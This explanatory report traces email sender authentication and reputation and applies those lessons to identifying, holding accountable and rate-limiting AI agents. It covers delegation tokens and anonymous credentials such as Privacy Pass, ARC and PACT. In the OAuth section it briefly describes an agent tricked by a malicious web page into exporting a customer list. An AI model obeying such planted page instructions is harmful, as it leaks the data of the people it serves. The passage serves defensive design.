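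Wong (2005), the founder of one of the authentication schemes that followed, pointed out that blocklists could only react to spam already sent, that wrong entries hurt innocent senders and were hard to correct, and that there were 4.3 billion IP addresses to track. By then, spammers were also sending from home computers they had infected with viruses, so receivers needed to identify senders by a name that lasted longer than an IP address.

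### One message, three checks

Suppose the hotel emails a booking confirmation from its server at 192.0.2.10. The message carries two sender addresses. The envelope address, which readers rarely see, is where undeliverable mail returns, and the From address is the one that the guest's mail program displays. The hotel has published three records in DNS (shortened here):

```
hotel.example                   "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 -all"
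mail1._domainkey.hotel.example  "v=DKIM1; p=MIIBIjAN..."
_dmarc.hotel.example            "v=DMARC1; p=reject"
```

The first record uses the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which was developed in 2003 and 2004. The record lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, here a block of 16 addresses. With `-all`, the domain owner asks receivers to reject mail from any other server. Receivers apply SPF to the domain in the envelope address.

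The second holds a public key for DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a 2007 standard. The hotel's server signs the text and selected headers of each message, and the receiver uses the key to check the signature, much as a website does under Web Bot Auth.

Neither check covers the From address, which is the one the guest sees. Under Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), which a group of companies published in 2012, a message passes only if SPF or DKIM passes for the domain in the From address. In the DMARC record, the domain's owner also asks receivers to take no action on messages that fail (`none`), treat them as suspicious (`quarantine`) or refuse them (`reject`).

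| What happens to the message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel sends it directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The guest's old university address forwards it unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A family mailing list adds a footer and resends it under its own envelope address | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
| A forger sends it from 203.0.113.5 as the hotel | Fail | No signature | Fail |
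| A forger uses its own domain in the envelope and signature, but the hotel's in From | Pass, for the forger's domain | Pass, for the forger's domain | Fail |
| A fraudster sends it from hotel-bookings.example, with records of its own | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The mailing list is legitimate, but a receiver that follows the hotel's policy will still refuse its copy. Failures like this are one reason many domain owners never move beyond a policy of `none`. The last row shows the larger gap. Lemos reports in *Google's DMARC Push Pays Off, but Email Security Challenges Remain* that phishers responded to DMARC by registering lookalike domains and setting up DMARC on those.

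### Spammers published records too

Wong wrote in July 2005 that all senders could authenticate themselves and that "Spammers will too." Some were already doing so the year before. In September 2004 the security company CipherTrust reported in *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* that 34 percent more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks at its customers. The figure seems to compare numbers of messages, so it may only reflect that spam outnumbered legitimate mail. Bortzmeyer (2004), a network engineer, called the study very weak and found SPF records from spammers "very uncommon" in a personal spam folder. A rival company, MX Logic, found that 16 percent of more than 400,000 spam messages came from domains with published SPF records, according to iTnews' *Spammers using new email authentication protocol*. Callaghan (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, gave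 MX Logic's figure as 10 percent.

In 2006 Eric Allman, DKIM's lead editor, described the limits of sender authentication by saying, "Authentication is authentication and nothing more" (The Register, *Email authentication gaining steam*, 2006). *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* (Mori, Takahashi and colleagues, 2011) found SPF records on 58 percent of the 500 most popular websites' domains and on 37 percent of about 66,000 domains from a spam blocklist. Some of the spam domains authorised every IPv4 address, so mail from any hijacked computer using IPv4 would pass the SPF check.

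### A name for reputation to attach to

Gmail was already using spammers' authenticated domains to identify their mail. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) described how it scored each authenticated domain by the share of its mail that wasn't spam, and *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarised the details. Gmail based the score on users' "Report Spam" clicks and on how it had classified the domain's earlier messages. It sent mail from domains scoring below about 5 percent to the spam folder and mail from those above about 80 percent to the inbox. A content filter decided the rest. Most domains scored near one end or the other, so the score alone settled most cases.

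Authentication alone would have achieved little. According to the same summary, Gmail could authenticate about 74 percent of legitimate messages and 40 percent of spam. If half of all incoming mail had been spam, only 74 / (74 + 40), or 65 percent, of authenticated messages would have been legitimate. Authentication is therefore a much weaker basis for delivering a message than a domain's history of thousands of messages with hardly any complaints. Neil Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, told Lemos that it would be desirable for every attack to be authenticated because that would give defenders stronger signals.

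Wong wanted online identities to last long enough to earn a stable reputation, but saw no need to tie them to real people, partly out of concern for whistleblowers. Wong predicted that spammers would respond by buying domains and leaving them dormant until they looked respectable, taking over respected domains whose registration had lapsed, and voting for their own mail from fake accounts. Spammers still use the last trick. In September 2026 the email company Validity launched a blocklist of more than a million domains whose owners build up a reputation by faking engagement between accounts they control, according to Unspam's *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026).

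Spammers also exploited the reputations of legitimate mail services. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) reports that they opened thousands of accounts at free services whose outgoing mail passed SPF and DKIM, and had people solve the sign-up CAPTCHAs. Google therefore had to filter the mail its users sent as well as the mail they received. A hosted agent service has the same problem, because one customer's abuse harms the reputation that all its customers share.

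Mistakes can be just as damaging. One company meant to authorise eight addresses in its SPF record but typed `/8` instead of `/29`, which authorised 16,777,216. Spammers were using some of those addresses, so their spam passed SPF as the company's mail. Word to the Wise, an email consultancy, found that this had ruined the company's reputation at Gmail.

### The 2024 rules and what they changed

DMARC spread slowly while authentication was optional. Domain owners had to find every service that sent mail in their name and risked losing some of that mail, while the benefit depended on whether receivers checked DMARC. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that only 29.1 percent of the top 1.8 million domains had valid records in 2023, eleven years after DMARC was published.

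The large mailbox providers then made authentication a condition of delivery. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that Gmail had begun requiring some form of authentication in 2022 and that unauthenticated messages had since fallen by 75 percent. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo went further with bulk senders. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts in a day. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must:

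- pass both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record (`none` is enough), and match the From address to at least one of the two checks
- let recipients leave marketing lists with one click
- keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent, and preferably below 0.1 percent

For a sender of 5,000 messages, 0.3 percent is 15 complaints. This last rule is the one that deals with unwanted mail, and Google can apply it because the first rule establishes who sent the mail.

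Google says that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65 percent drop that implies a fall from about 408 billion to 143 billion. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* adds that 50 percent more bulk senders began following best practice. Both figures measure compliance with the rule, and the count of unauthenticated mail falls as much when a spammer starts to authenticate as when one gives up. Users also reported 35 percent fewer scams early in the 2024 holiday season, which is the closest figure to a measure of harm, but Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits that drop to new security features in general. It is therefore unknown how much the rules reduced the spam people received.

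Enforcement has since tightened. Microsoft began rejecting unauthenticated bulk mail to its consumer mailboxes in May 2025, as Unspam reports, and Google stepped up temporary and permanent rejections that November. DMARC became a formal IETF standard only on May 20, 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), long after the main providers had required it for bulk senders.

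*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5 percent of 12 million domains. EasyDMARC found valid DMARC records on 52.1 percent of its top domains in early 2026, but only 22.9 percent asked receivers to quarantine or reject failures. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found a similar rate of enforcement in July 2026, when 46.9 percent of the popular domains with a DMARC record enforced it. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, requested no action and no reports. The 2024 rules required a record, and many owners published the minimum that would comply. If CDNs require agent operators to publish agent cards, many operators will probably publish copied ones.

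Adoption is far lower among all registered domains, most of which send little or no mail. Lemos cites a count from early 2025 in which about 87 percent of domains had no DMARC record.

### Large providers and small senders

Email has become much more concentrated. Among the popular domains in Berezin's data that receive mail, the share running their own server fell from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8 percent of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8 percent. A policy change at either company affects a large part of the world's email. Berezin writes that anyone who has recently tried to get mail from a new server accepted at scale knows how difficult it is.

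Authentication is unlikely to be the main cause. Google and Microsoft bundle mail with office software, and many businesses would rather not run a server. SPF and DKIM records cost nothing, and the strictest rules exempt anyone who sends fewer than 5,000 messages a day. Berezin's data contain 36,455 mail server names that match no known provider, so independent mail is still in use.

Small senders find it harder to build a reputation than to authenticate their mail. A new server has no sending history, and a club that sends 200 messages a month may never build up enough to matter much. Even established senders have little recourse if a provider misjudges them. Unspam reports that for about a week in February 2026, Outlook.com limited or rejected mail from long-standing, correctly authenticated senders, citing the reputation of their IP addresses. Microsoft acknowledged only that it was temporarily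 rejecting some addresses at higher rates.

### When somebody else gets the benefit

Email authentication spread partly because it helped those who adopted it. A bank with a DMARC record protects its own name, and a shop that authenticates gets its newsletters delivered. Source-address filtering lacks that incentive, which has held back its adoption.

An attacker can put a false source address on a packet. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to many servers using the victim's address, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The network the attacker uses could easily prevent this by dropping outgoing packets whose source address doesn't belong to one of its customers. The IETF recommended this in 2000 in BCP 38 (Best Current Practice 38).

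More than a quarter of a century later, some networks still don't filter. A network that filters has to configure and maintain the filters, and it may cut off a customer who legitimately uses addresses from two providers. Filtering protects victims elsewhere, but the network itself remains exposed to packets with false addresses from networks that don't filter. Other networks also struggle to punish a network that doesn't filter, because the false addresses hide where the packets came from. Open relays couldn't hide this way, because a mail server must complete a two-way connection before it can deliver anything, which reveals its real IP address to the blocklists.

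Signing an agent's requests is closer to email authentication if sites treat signed requests better. Slowing down when a site is overloaded looks more like BCP 38, because it makes the operator's product slower while mainly helping the site. Sites can change that only if they can identify and reward the operators that slow down, so operators may have to start signing requests first.

### How far agents resemble email

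As with email, sending another agent request costs almost nothing, large intermediaries do much of the filtering, and the verified name is a domain that anyone can buy. Wong cited reports of over a thousand domains registered for spam each week. A limit on each domain, like a limit on each rented IP address, only makes evasion more expensive. If domains cost $10 each and the hotel allows each unfamiliar one 1,000 requests a day, a collector who wants 100,000 a day must spend $1,000 on 100 domains. This holds only if the hotel counts subdomains together, because a domain's owner can create them for free. Google does this for mail, adding messages from promotions.solarmora.com to the total for solarmora.com. Unspam reports that Microsoft limits new business customers to 10 percent of the normal sending quota in their first month and 25 percent in their second.

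Websites have much less time to decide, though. A mail server can read the whole message before delivering it. It can also use greylisting, which temporarily refuses mail from an unknown sender because legitimate servers try again and spammers often don't. Few people notice if an email arrives ten minutes late. A web request needs an answer in a fraction of a second and contains little beyond the address of a page, so the site must either have a reputation already recorded for the sender or use a cautious default.

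Mail providers also have millions of users who report unwanted messages, while site operators get no such reports about page requests. Site operators can count requests, check them against robots.txt and trace fraudulent payments, but they may never learn what a crawler that followed their rules did with the pages.

The most important difference from email is that websites can't realistically refuse all unauthenticated traffic. TechRadar's *Security measures successfully reducing online spam and phishing* reports that by about 2013, 91.4 percent of legitimate mail to Gmail came from authenticated senders. The remaining senders could all set up the records too, so Google could eventually refuse those that didn't. On the web, people using ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a site that refused unsigned requests would turn them away. A site that wants agents to sign therefore has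 to offer them something in return, such as a higher rate limit.

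## How can a website hold one user responsible behind a shared agent?

A website can single out one user behind a shared agent only if the request contains something that distinguishes that user from the operator's other customers. If the user has an account with the site, the login distinguishes them. Otherwise, the site depends on the operator to say which customer sent the request.

Suppose one operator's agents bring the hotel 10,000 honest customers a month, each worth €2 in profit, and 20 fraudsters who cost it €500 each. If the hotel blocks the operator, it avoids €10,000 in fraud but gives up €20,000 in profit, so it tolerates the fraud. With 50 fraudsters, the fraud costs €25,000, and the hotel does better to block the operator. If it could block only the fraudsters, it would keep the €20,000 in both cases.

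### Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle

Cloudflare's position paper of November 5, 2026, by Bryan Becker, addresses this problem. Rijo reports that it covers hosted agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Its central rule, the Intermediation Principle, is that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Under this principle, a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who sends an agent, as if the user had visited directly. The agent and its operator should also be accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once.

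Becker lists 14 problems and argues that the harm from nearly all of them falls on sites. They include lost advertising income, greater difficulty recognising loyal customers, and fraud, such as disputed purchases and abused passwords. Becker also adds a four-level scale of user identity, which gives sites options between knowing nothing about a user and knowing the user's name.

The principle of treating direct and agent visits alike is persuasive for customers with accounts, who shouldn't escape a ban or lose their loyalty discount because they used an agent. How it applies to people who only read is less clear. Anyone can open the hotel's room list today without giving a name, so under this principle an agent should be able to open it for an unnamed user too. Readers also never had a duty to look at the advertisements.

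Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which is meant to take the work to standards bodies, but it hasn't named the members. Who they are matters because the scheme needs operators to pass on information about their users, but most of the benefits Becker describes go to sites.

### Blocking one account

Cloudflare's customers can already use a Hashed User ID to act against one user behind a shared agent. When somebody logs in to a site, Cloudflare runs the username through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking string. The same username always produces the same string on that site, but a different one on other sites. The site can then review that account's activity or block the account without blocking the agent's other users. Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare doesn't store the username.

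An operator can't misreport this identifier, because Cloudflare computes it from the login. An abuser can open another account, but Lee argues that creating credible accounts takes far more effort than changing IP addresses. The feature is still limited to some of Cloudflare's enterprise customers, and Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* says each site must turn it on.

The account's owner may also be innocent. Lee reports that 41 percent of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. Many of those logins probably came from real customers reusing an old password, but a thief with the right password looks the same to the website. A temporary block and a password reset would therefore be fairer than a permanent ban.

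### A pseudonym from the operator

Hashed User IDs don't help when an agent searches for rooms without logging in. The operator could instead attach a pseudonym to each request, computed as

*p* = *H*(*k*, *u*, *s*)

where *H* is a hash function, *k* is a secret that only the operator has, *u* is the customer's account number with the operator, and *s* is the name of the site. The hotel would see the same *p* whenever that customer's agent returned, and could limit it to 60 pages a minute or block it. It couldn't work out *u*, and a rival hotel would see a different pseudonym for the same person.

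If the operator signs the request, nobody else can alter the user's pseudonym, but the operator can still lie about it. It could give a blocked user a new pseudonym, blame the wrong user, or give a heavy user ten pseudonyms to get ten allowances. A cap on the operator's total requests makes extra pseudonyms much less useful, since their requests would use up capacity shared with the operator's other users.

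A total cap doesn't stop a fraudster from returning under a new name. The hotel might notice the same payment card and reduce the operator's allowance. The threat of a smaller allowance should work on a large operator whose customers want to book hotels, but hardly at all on one that exists to serve abusers.

### What a delegation token adds

The hotel can tell from a pseudonym which user is responsible, but not what that user asked for. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* reports that merchants want to know whether an agent represents a known customer and what the customer told it to do.

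OAuth, which Wikimedia uses to give software access to accounts, can partly solve this problem. It has existed for nearly two decades, and people use it whenever they let an application read their calendar without giving it their password (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). The application gets a token, a short piece of data that permits certain actions for a limited time.

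Suppose a traveller with an account at the hotel wants two nights in Lisbon at no more than €120 a night. The purchase could go like this:

1. The agent sends the traveller to the hotel's own login page, so the agent never handles the password.
2. The page shows what the agent is asking for: one booking in Lisbon, two nights, at most €240 in total, within the next hour. The traveller approves.
3. The hotel's authorization server, the machine that issues tokens, gives the operator a token containing those terms.
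4. The agent finds a room at €112 a night and sends the token with its booking request.
5. The hotel checks the token and the terms, accepts the booking at €224, and records that the agent has used its permission.

The token might contain the following, with invented values:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hotel.example",
  "aud": "https://hotel.example/bookings",
  "sub": "guest-7f3a",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agents.example" },
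  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "room_booking", "city": "Lisbon",
    "nights": 2, "max_total": "240.00", "currency": "EUR"
  }],
  "iat": 1796428800, "exp": 1796432400,
  "jti": "b81c",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
}
```

`iss` is the issuer and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. `sub` identifies the traveller by a pseudonym, and `act` identifies the agent acting for them. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, an hour apart, and `jti` is a serial number that lets the hotel refuse a second booking made with the same token. If the agent tried to book a room at €130 a night, the two-night total of €260 would exceed the limit and the hotel would refuse.

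The traveller can revoke the permission on the hotel's account page. Because the hotel issued the token, it can check its own records and refuse the token immediately. If another company had issued the token, the hotel would have to check with that company each time the token was used, or accept it until it expired.

Many agents don't work this way. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes agents that use the user's own token, so every log shows the user acting. If a malicious web page tricks such an agent into exporting a company's customer list, the records show an employee doing it. An OAuth extension called token exchange, published in January 2020, fixes this by putting both the user and the agent in one token, as in the `sub` and `act` lines above.

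Naming the agent would make the incident easier to investigate but wouldn't prevent it. The terms of the token do more to limit the damage. An agent fooled by a web page could still book a terrible hotel room for €240, but it couldn't book ten. The traveller has to approve each purchase, though, and people who see many such prompts may stop reading them. The site also has to run an authorization server, and the traveller needs an account there. That effort is reasonable for a booking but not for opening a page, so delegation tokens will do little to reduce the load on websites.

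### Proposals from research

Researchers proposed much of this before personal agents became common. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier and making information about the instance available to anyone who deals with it. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to contact. They thought identifiers were most warranted where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments. But a session identifier wouldn't help the hotel recognise an abuser who starts another session.

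*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fills that gap with identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company. It also covers ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. A hotel may find it as useful to be able to cancel a mistaken booking as to know who made it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a version based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related system behind many "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third records what the user has delegated to the agent. The paper also proposes turning instructions in ordinary language into structured permissions. This is harder for a request like "somewhere quiet" than for a price limit like "under €120 a night", and a hotel can enforce only what the token expresses.

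### Drafts and trials in 2026

Standards groups have several competing versions of these ideas. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, notes that two independent proposals are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An IETF group on software identity is working on a third proposal, the AI Identity Management System.

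The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI systems to tools and data, already uses OAuth. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements in the July revision that clarify which parties trust one another. One request may involve a user, several client and server programs, more than one authorization server and the database that returns the result.

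There is little public evidence from trials. In April 2026, the company Vouched gave a live demonstration of a system named MCP-I, including delegation credentials and audit trails, according to minutes from a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group. A demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it gives little evidence about whether millions of users would understand what they were approving or whether operators would report honestly.

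### Agents that hire other agents

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, perhaps one run by a different company. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, says that each step should only narrow the authority. If the traveller's agent may spend €240 on a hotel, it could give a booking agent permission to spend €224 on one room. According to the draft, the hotel usually can't use existing tokens to verify this for itself across several steps. Token exchange can list earlier agents in the chain, but Darinor observes that nobody yet enforces it.

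Narrowing each permission also doesn't limit total spending. If an agent lets two helpers spend €240 each, neither exceeds the original grant, but together they could spend €480. The hotel can prevent this on its own site by counting all bookings against one serial number. If a card company issued a permission valid at many hotels, the card company would have to keep the count, because no hotel would see the bookings made at the others.

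In May 2026, Kühlewind submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF session on tracing what agents do for users across services. The IETF declined the request in July, though a session on the subject took place at its San Francisco meeting later that year. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let an investigator reconstruct every step from the user's intent to the final action. In reply to the proposal, an engineer named Sweeney asked for guidance on chains in which one service uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Such chains would be common on today's web, and a single such step could leave a gap in the record.

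Even a complete record may not settle who should answer for a mistake. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, warn that "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice" when actions pass through many agents and platforms. (The law on liability is a separate question.)

### Local agents and stolen tokens

A local agent in the user's own browser poses almost the opposite problem from a hosted one. The site can see the customer's account and block it, but often can't tell whether the customer or the agent clicked "Buy". The agent can also do anything the logged-in session allows, so the €240 limit exists only in its instructions. A site could ask the customer for a fresh confirmation before a large payment, provided the agent can't give it itself.

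If a token works for whoever holds it, a thief can use it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to the agent's key. The `cnf` line in the example contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent must sign each request with the matching private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. On December 3, 2026, Shekh-Yusef's *Cal for adoption* asked the OAuth working group whether to adopt a setting that lets an authorization server announce that it requires DPoP. DPoP doesn't help if the thief also takes the private key or persuades the agent to make the request. In those cases, only the spending limit and the one-hour expiry still offer protection.

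### Users who want no lasting pseudonym

Some people have good reason to avoid even a pseudonym. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines somebody who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that receives those instructions learns much more than one that sees only page visits, and a full audit trail would preserve this kind of detail.

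If the operator gives a user a different pseudonym on each site, sites can't match customers by pseudonym, but they can still match them by email address or card number. The operator also sees everything the user does through the agent. Within one site, a permanent pseudonym lets the site link a search for a wheelchair-accessible room in March to a booking in November. The operator could change pseudonyms every month, but then a ban would last a month at most, and an abuser blocked on the 30th would be back almost immediately.

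Flanagan notes that a site can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A hotel, for example, needs to know that somebody will pay for the room, but for a search it may need to know only that the visitor hasn't used up a fair allowance. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a site which already knows a customer could issue what they call Private Access Control Tokens. If a user doesn't want a lasting pseudonym, the token would have to prove that they have some allowance left without linking their visits.

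## Can agents be rate-limited without being identified?

Anonymous credentials let a site limit an agent's requests without learning who sent them, or even which requests came from the same agent. The simplest kind already has large deployments, but the kinds that would suit agents better are still drafts. With all of them, a limit on each credential means little if one party can collect a thousand credentials, which cryptography can't prevent.

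Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm by operating at scale, so a site can stop such abuse without identifying visitors if it knows whether each one is staying within a reasonable limit. That is true of overload and spam, but not of fraud.

### Signing a token without seeing it

The simplest scheme, Privacy Pass, dates from 2018. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), it was first meant to reduce the number of CAPTCHAs that Cloudflare showed to users of Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses. A visitor who solved one CAPTCHA received several tokens and could later use them at other sites instead of solving more.

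The issuer signs each token without seeing it. One version uses RSA, a common signature method, and the arithmetic works even with tiny numbers (real ones have more than 600 digits):

1. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and dividing by 33, which leaves the original number as the remainder.
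2. The visitor's browser picks a random token number, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7.
3. The issuer checks that the visitor deserves a token and signs the 7, which gives 28.
4. The browser divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14, a valid signature on 5.
5. At the hotel's site, the browser presents 5 and 14. The site cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 5. It accepts the token and records the 5, so nobody can spend it twice.

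The issuer saw 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14. It can't work out the 5 from the 7, because a browser with token number 13 and blinding factor 4 would also have sent 7. Even if the issuer and the hotel compare their records, they can't match the visitor who received the token with the one who spent it.

Apple uses Privacy Pass in its Private Relay service, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches. Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026).

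Single-use tokens are awkward for rate limits, however. To let a traveller's agent make 100 requests a day at each of 20 sites, an issuer would have to sign 2,000 tokens every day. The agent could then use all 2,000 at one hotel's site, and the hotel could not tell that they came from the same holder.

### One credential, a hundred slots a day

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace a batch of tokens with a single credential that works a fixed number of times at each site (Yun, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2026).

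The credential contains a secret number *s*, which the issuer certifies without seeing it. If the limit is 100 requests per site per day, the holder has 100 numbered slots at each site each day. For every request, it picks an unused slot *i* and computes a tag

*t* = *F*(*s*, site, day, *i*)

where *F* is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. The holder sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site of a statement without revealing why it is true. Here the proof shows that an issuer certified the secret, that the holder computed the tag correctly, and that the slot is within the limit.

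At the hotel's site, a heavy user's requests might look like this:

| Request | Slot | Tag | Hotel's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on Monday | 62 | a91f | Accept |
| Second on Monday | 7 | 3c20 | Accept |
| 100th on Monday | 31 | 77d4 | Accept |
| 101st on Monday | 62 again | a91f again | Refuse, because the tag is a repeat |
| First on Tuesday | 62 | e05b | Accept |

The first 100 tags have no visible connection, so they could have come from 100 different people. On the 101st request, the holder must reuse a slot, which produces a tag that the hotel has already recorded. Each request includes its slot number, which leaks a little information, because two requests on the same day with the same slot number but different tags must come from different holders.

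If 5,000 agents use their full allowances, the hotel has to store 500,000 tags of 33 bytes each, or about 17 megabytes, which it can delete at midnight. ARC works only when the same party issues and checks the credentials. This suits a CDN, which could issue one credential that works 100 times a day at each site it serves.

The limit is crude, though. Like any daily quota, it allows sudden bursts. The hotel also can't cut off an abuser partway through the day. If the third request is an attack, the hotel can refuse it, but it won't recognise that the next 97 come from the same agent.

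### A balance the site can change

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), by Schlesinger and Katz, deal with that problem by storing a balance in the credential. The site can change the balance but can't read it, and the holder can't change it.

Suppose the hotel gives each new visitor 100 credits and deducts 1 for a stored page and 25 for a room search. To search, an agent with 60 credits left proves that it has at least 25, gives up its credential and receives a new one with 35. The hotel learns only that the agent had enough credits for the search. If the request looks abusive, the hotel can return a credential with a lower balance, or none at all. It can also add credits if the agent behaves well.

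An agent must wait for its replacement credential before it can make another request. If each exchange takes a fifth of a second, the 40 pages of the earlier hotel search would take at least 8 seconds. The wait slows down agents that make too many requests, but also honest agents that would otherwise open several pages at once.

Hidden balances also make some abuse harder to detect. A site can deduct credits each time a request looks slightly suspicious, and the deductions add up. But some scrapers can be detected only by a pattern across requests, such as requesting every page in alphabetical order. A site won't see that pattern unless it can link the requests by IP address or browser fingerprint.

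### Why the IETF dropped rate-limited credentials

In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed using anonymous credentials to rate-limit agents. That month, the IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted one such scheme, ARC, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it before the final stage (IETF, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025). By May 2026, the group was considering a quantum-resistant version, which was on the agenda for an interim meeting (IETF, 2026).

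The IETF working group stopped work on Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) on July 22. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (IETF, 2026) records that the group had been "unable to develop an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability" and would work on alternatives. The companion draft, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026), expired on September 3 as a dead working-group document.

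A site could record today's tags and link them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. ARC derives all of a holder's tags from one secret, so a computer that could recover the secret from a single tag could link years of that person's visits. Forgery is less urgent because it can't begin until such a computer exists. The RSA version of Privacy Pass doesn't have the privacy problem. Practically every token number is consistent with what the issuer saw, so even unlimited computing power can't pick out the right one.

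The most developed successor to ARC is Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE), though no single draft has formally replaced ARC. MoLE requires its privacy to hold even against an attacker with a quantum computer. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) includes ACT as one of three kinds of credential and leaves out ARC.

### Private Access Control Tokens

MoLE is the technical basis of Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced on June 22, 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. The design came out of a May workshop at Cloudflare's London office. Schlesinger (2026), of Google, reported that the participants' highest priority was to reduce friction for users by letting one site benefit from checks another had already made. They considered AI agents in browsers to be covered too.

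Mozilla's technical post describes three roles. An Anchor vouches for people it already knows, a Moderator sets a site's limits, and the user's browser carries credentials between them. For a traveller who pays for a VPN, it would work like this:

1. The VPN company acts as an Anchor and gives the traveller's browser a few Endorsements, which are single-use tokens in the style of Privacy Pass.
2. When the traveller first visits the hotel's site, the browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential from the hotel's Moderator. The Moderator is usually the site itself, but it can be a service that many sites share.
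3. The browser presents the Credential with later requests and gets back an updated one, much as with credit tokens.

A visitor without a suitable Endorsement could still get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in.

The Moderator learns that an Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it accepts, but not which one. This prevents the hotel from finding out that a visitor belongs to a particular bank or political forum. The drawback is that the Moderator must give everyone the same starting allowance. If the hotel accepts both a bank and a free email service, it can't give the bank's customers more, so it has to set the allowance low enough for the email service, the weaker Anchor. Visitors can then earn more through good behaviour.

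An agent can use PACT by carrying its user's Credentials, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, the operator can become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. With pseudonyms, the hotel can cap each operator's total requests. It would lose that safeguard if the operator were hidden among other Anchors, because it couldn't tell which requests to count against that operator.

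PACT does not prioritize agents that act on their own, with no person involved, but its design can accommodate them. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, state that the same system can serve autonomous crawlers, which would get Endorsements from Anchors of their own. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* is therefore only partly right to argue that PACT doesn't touch such agents.

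Progress since June has mostly been in written drafts. The main MoLE drafts date from July 6 and expire on January 7, 2027, and no IETF working group has adopted them. They specify the roles, the required properties and many of the message formats. The sections on changing keys, measuring each Anchor's abuse rate and assessing security were still largely to-do lists, and the cryptography document was incomplete. One of the proofs has an experimental program, and the IETF has set up a mailing list. Browser users can't benefit from this work yet.

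### Bots that a site can't single out

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), by Eric Rescorla and Richard Barnes, applies the same methods to bots as an alternative to Web Bot Auth. A bot would register with an Anchor, which might require a $100 payment or proof that the operator is a registered company. The site would learn that the Anchor had accepted the bot, but not which bot it was. The April version used ARC, and Rescorla and Barnes switched to MoLE in July.

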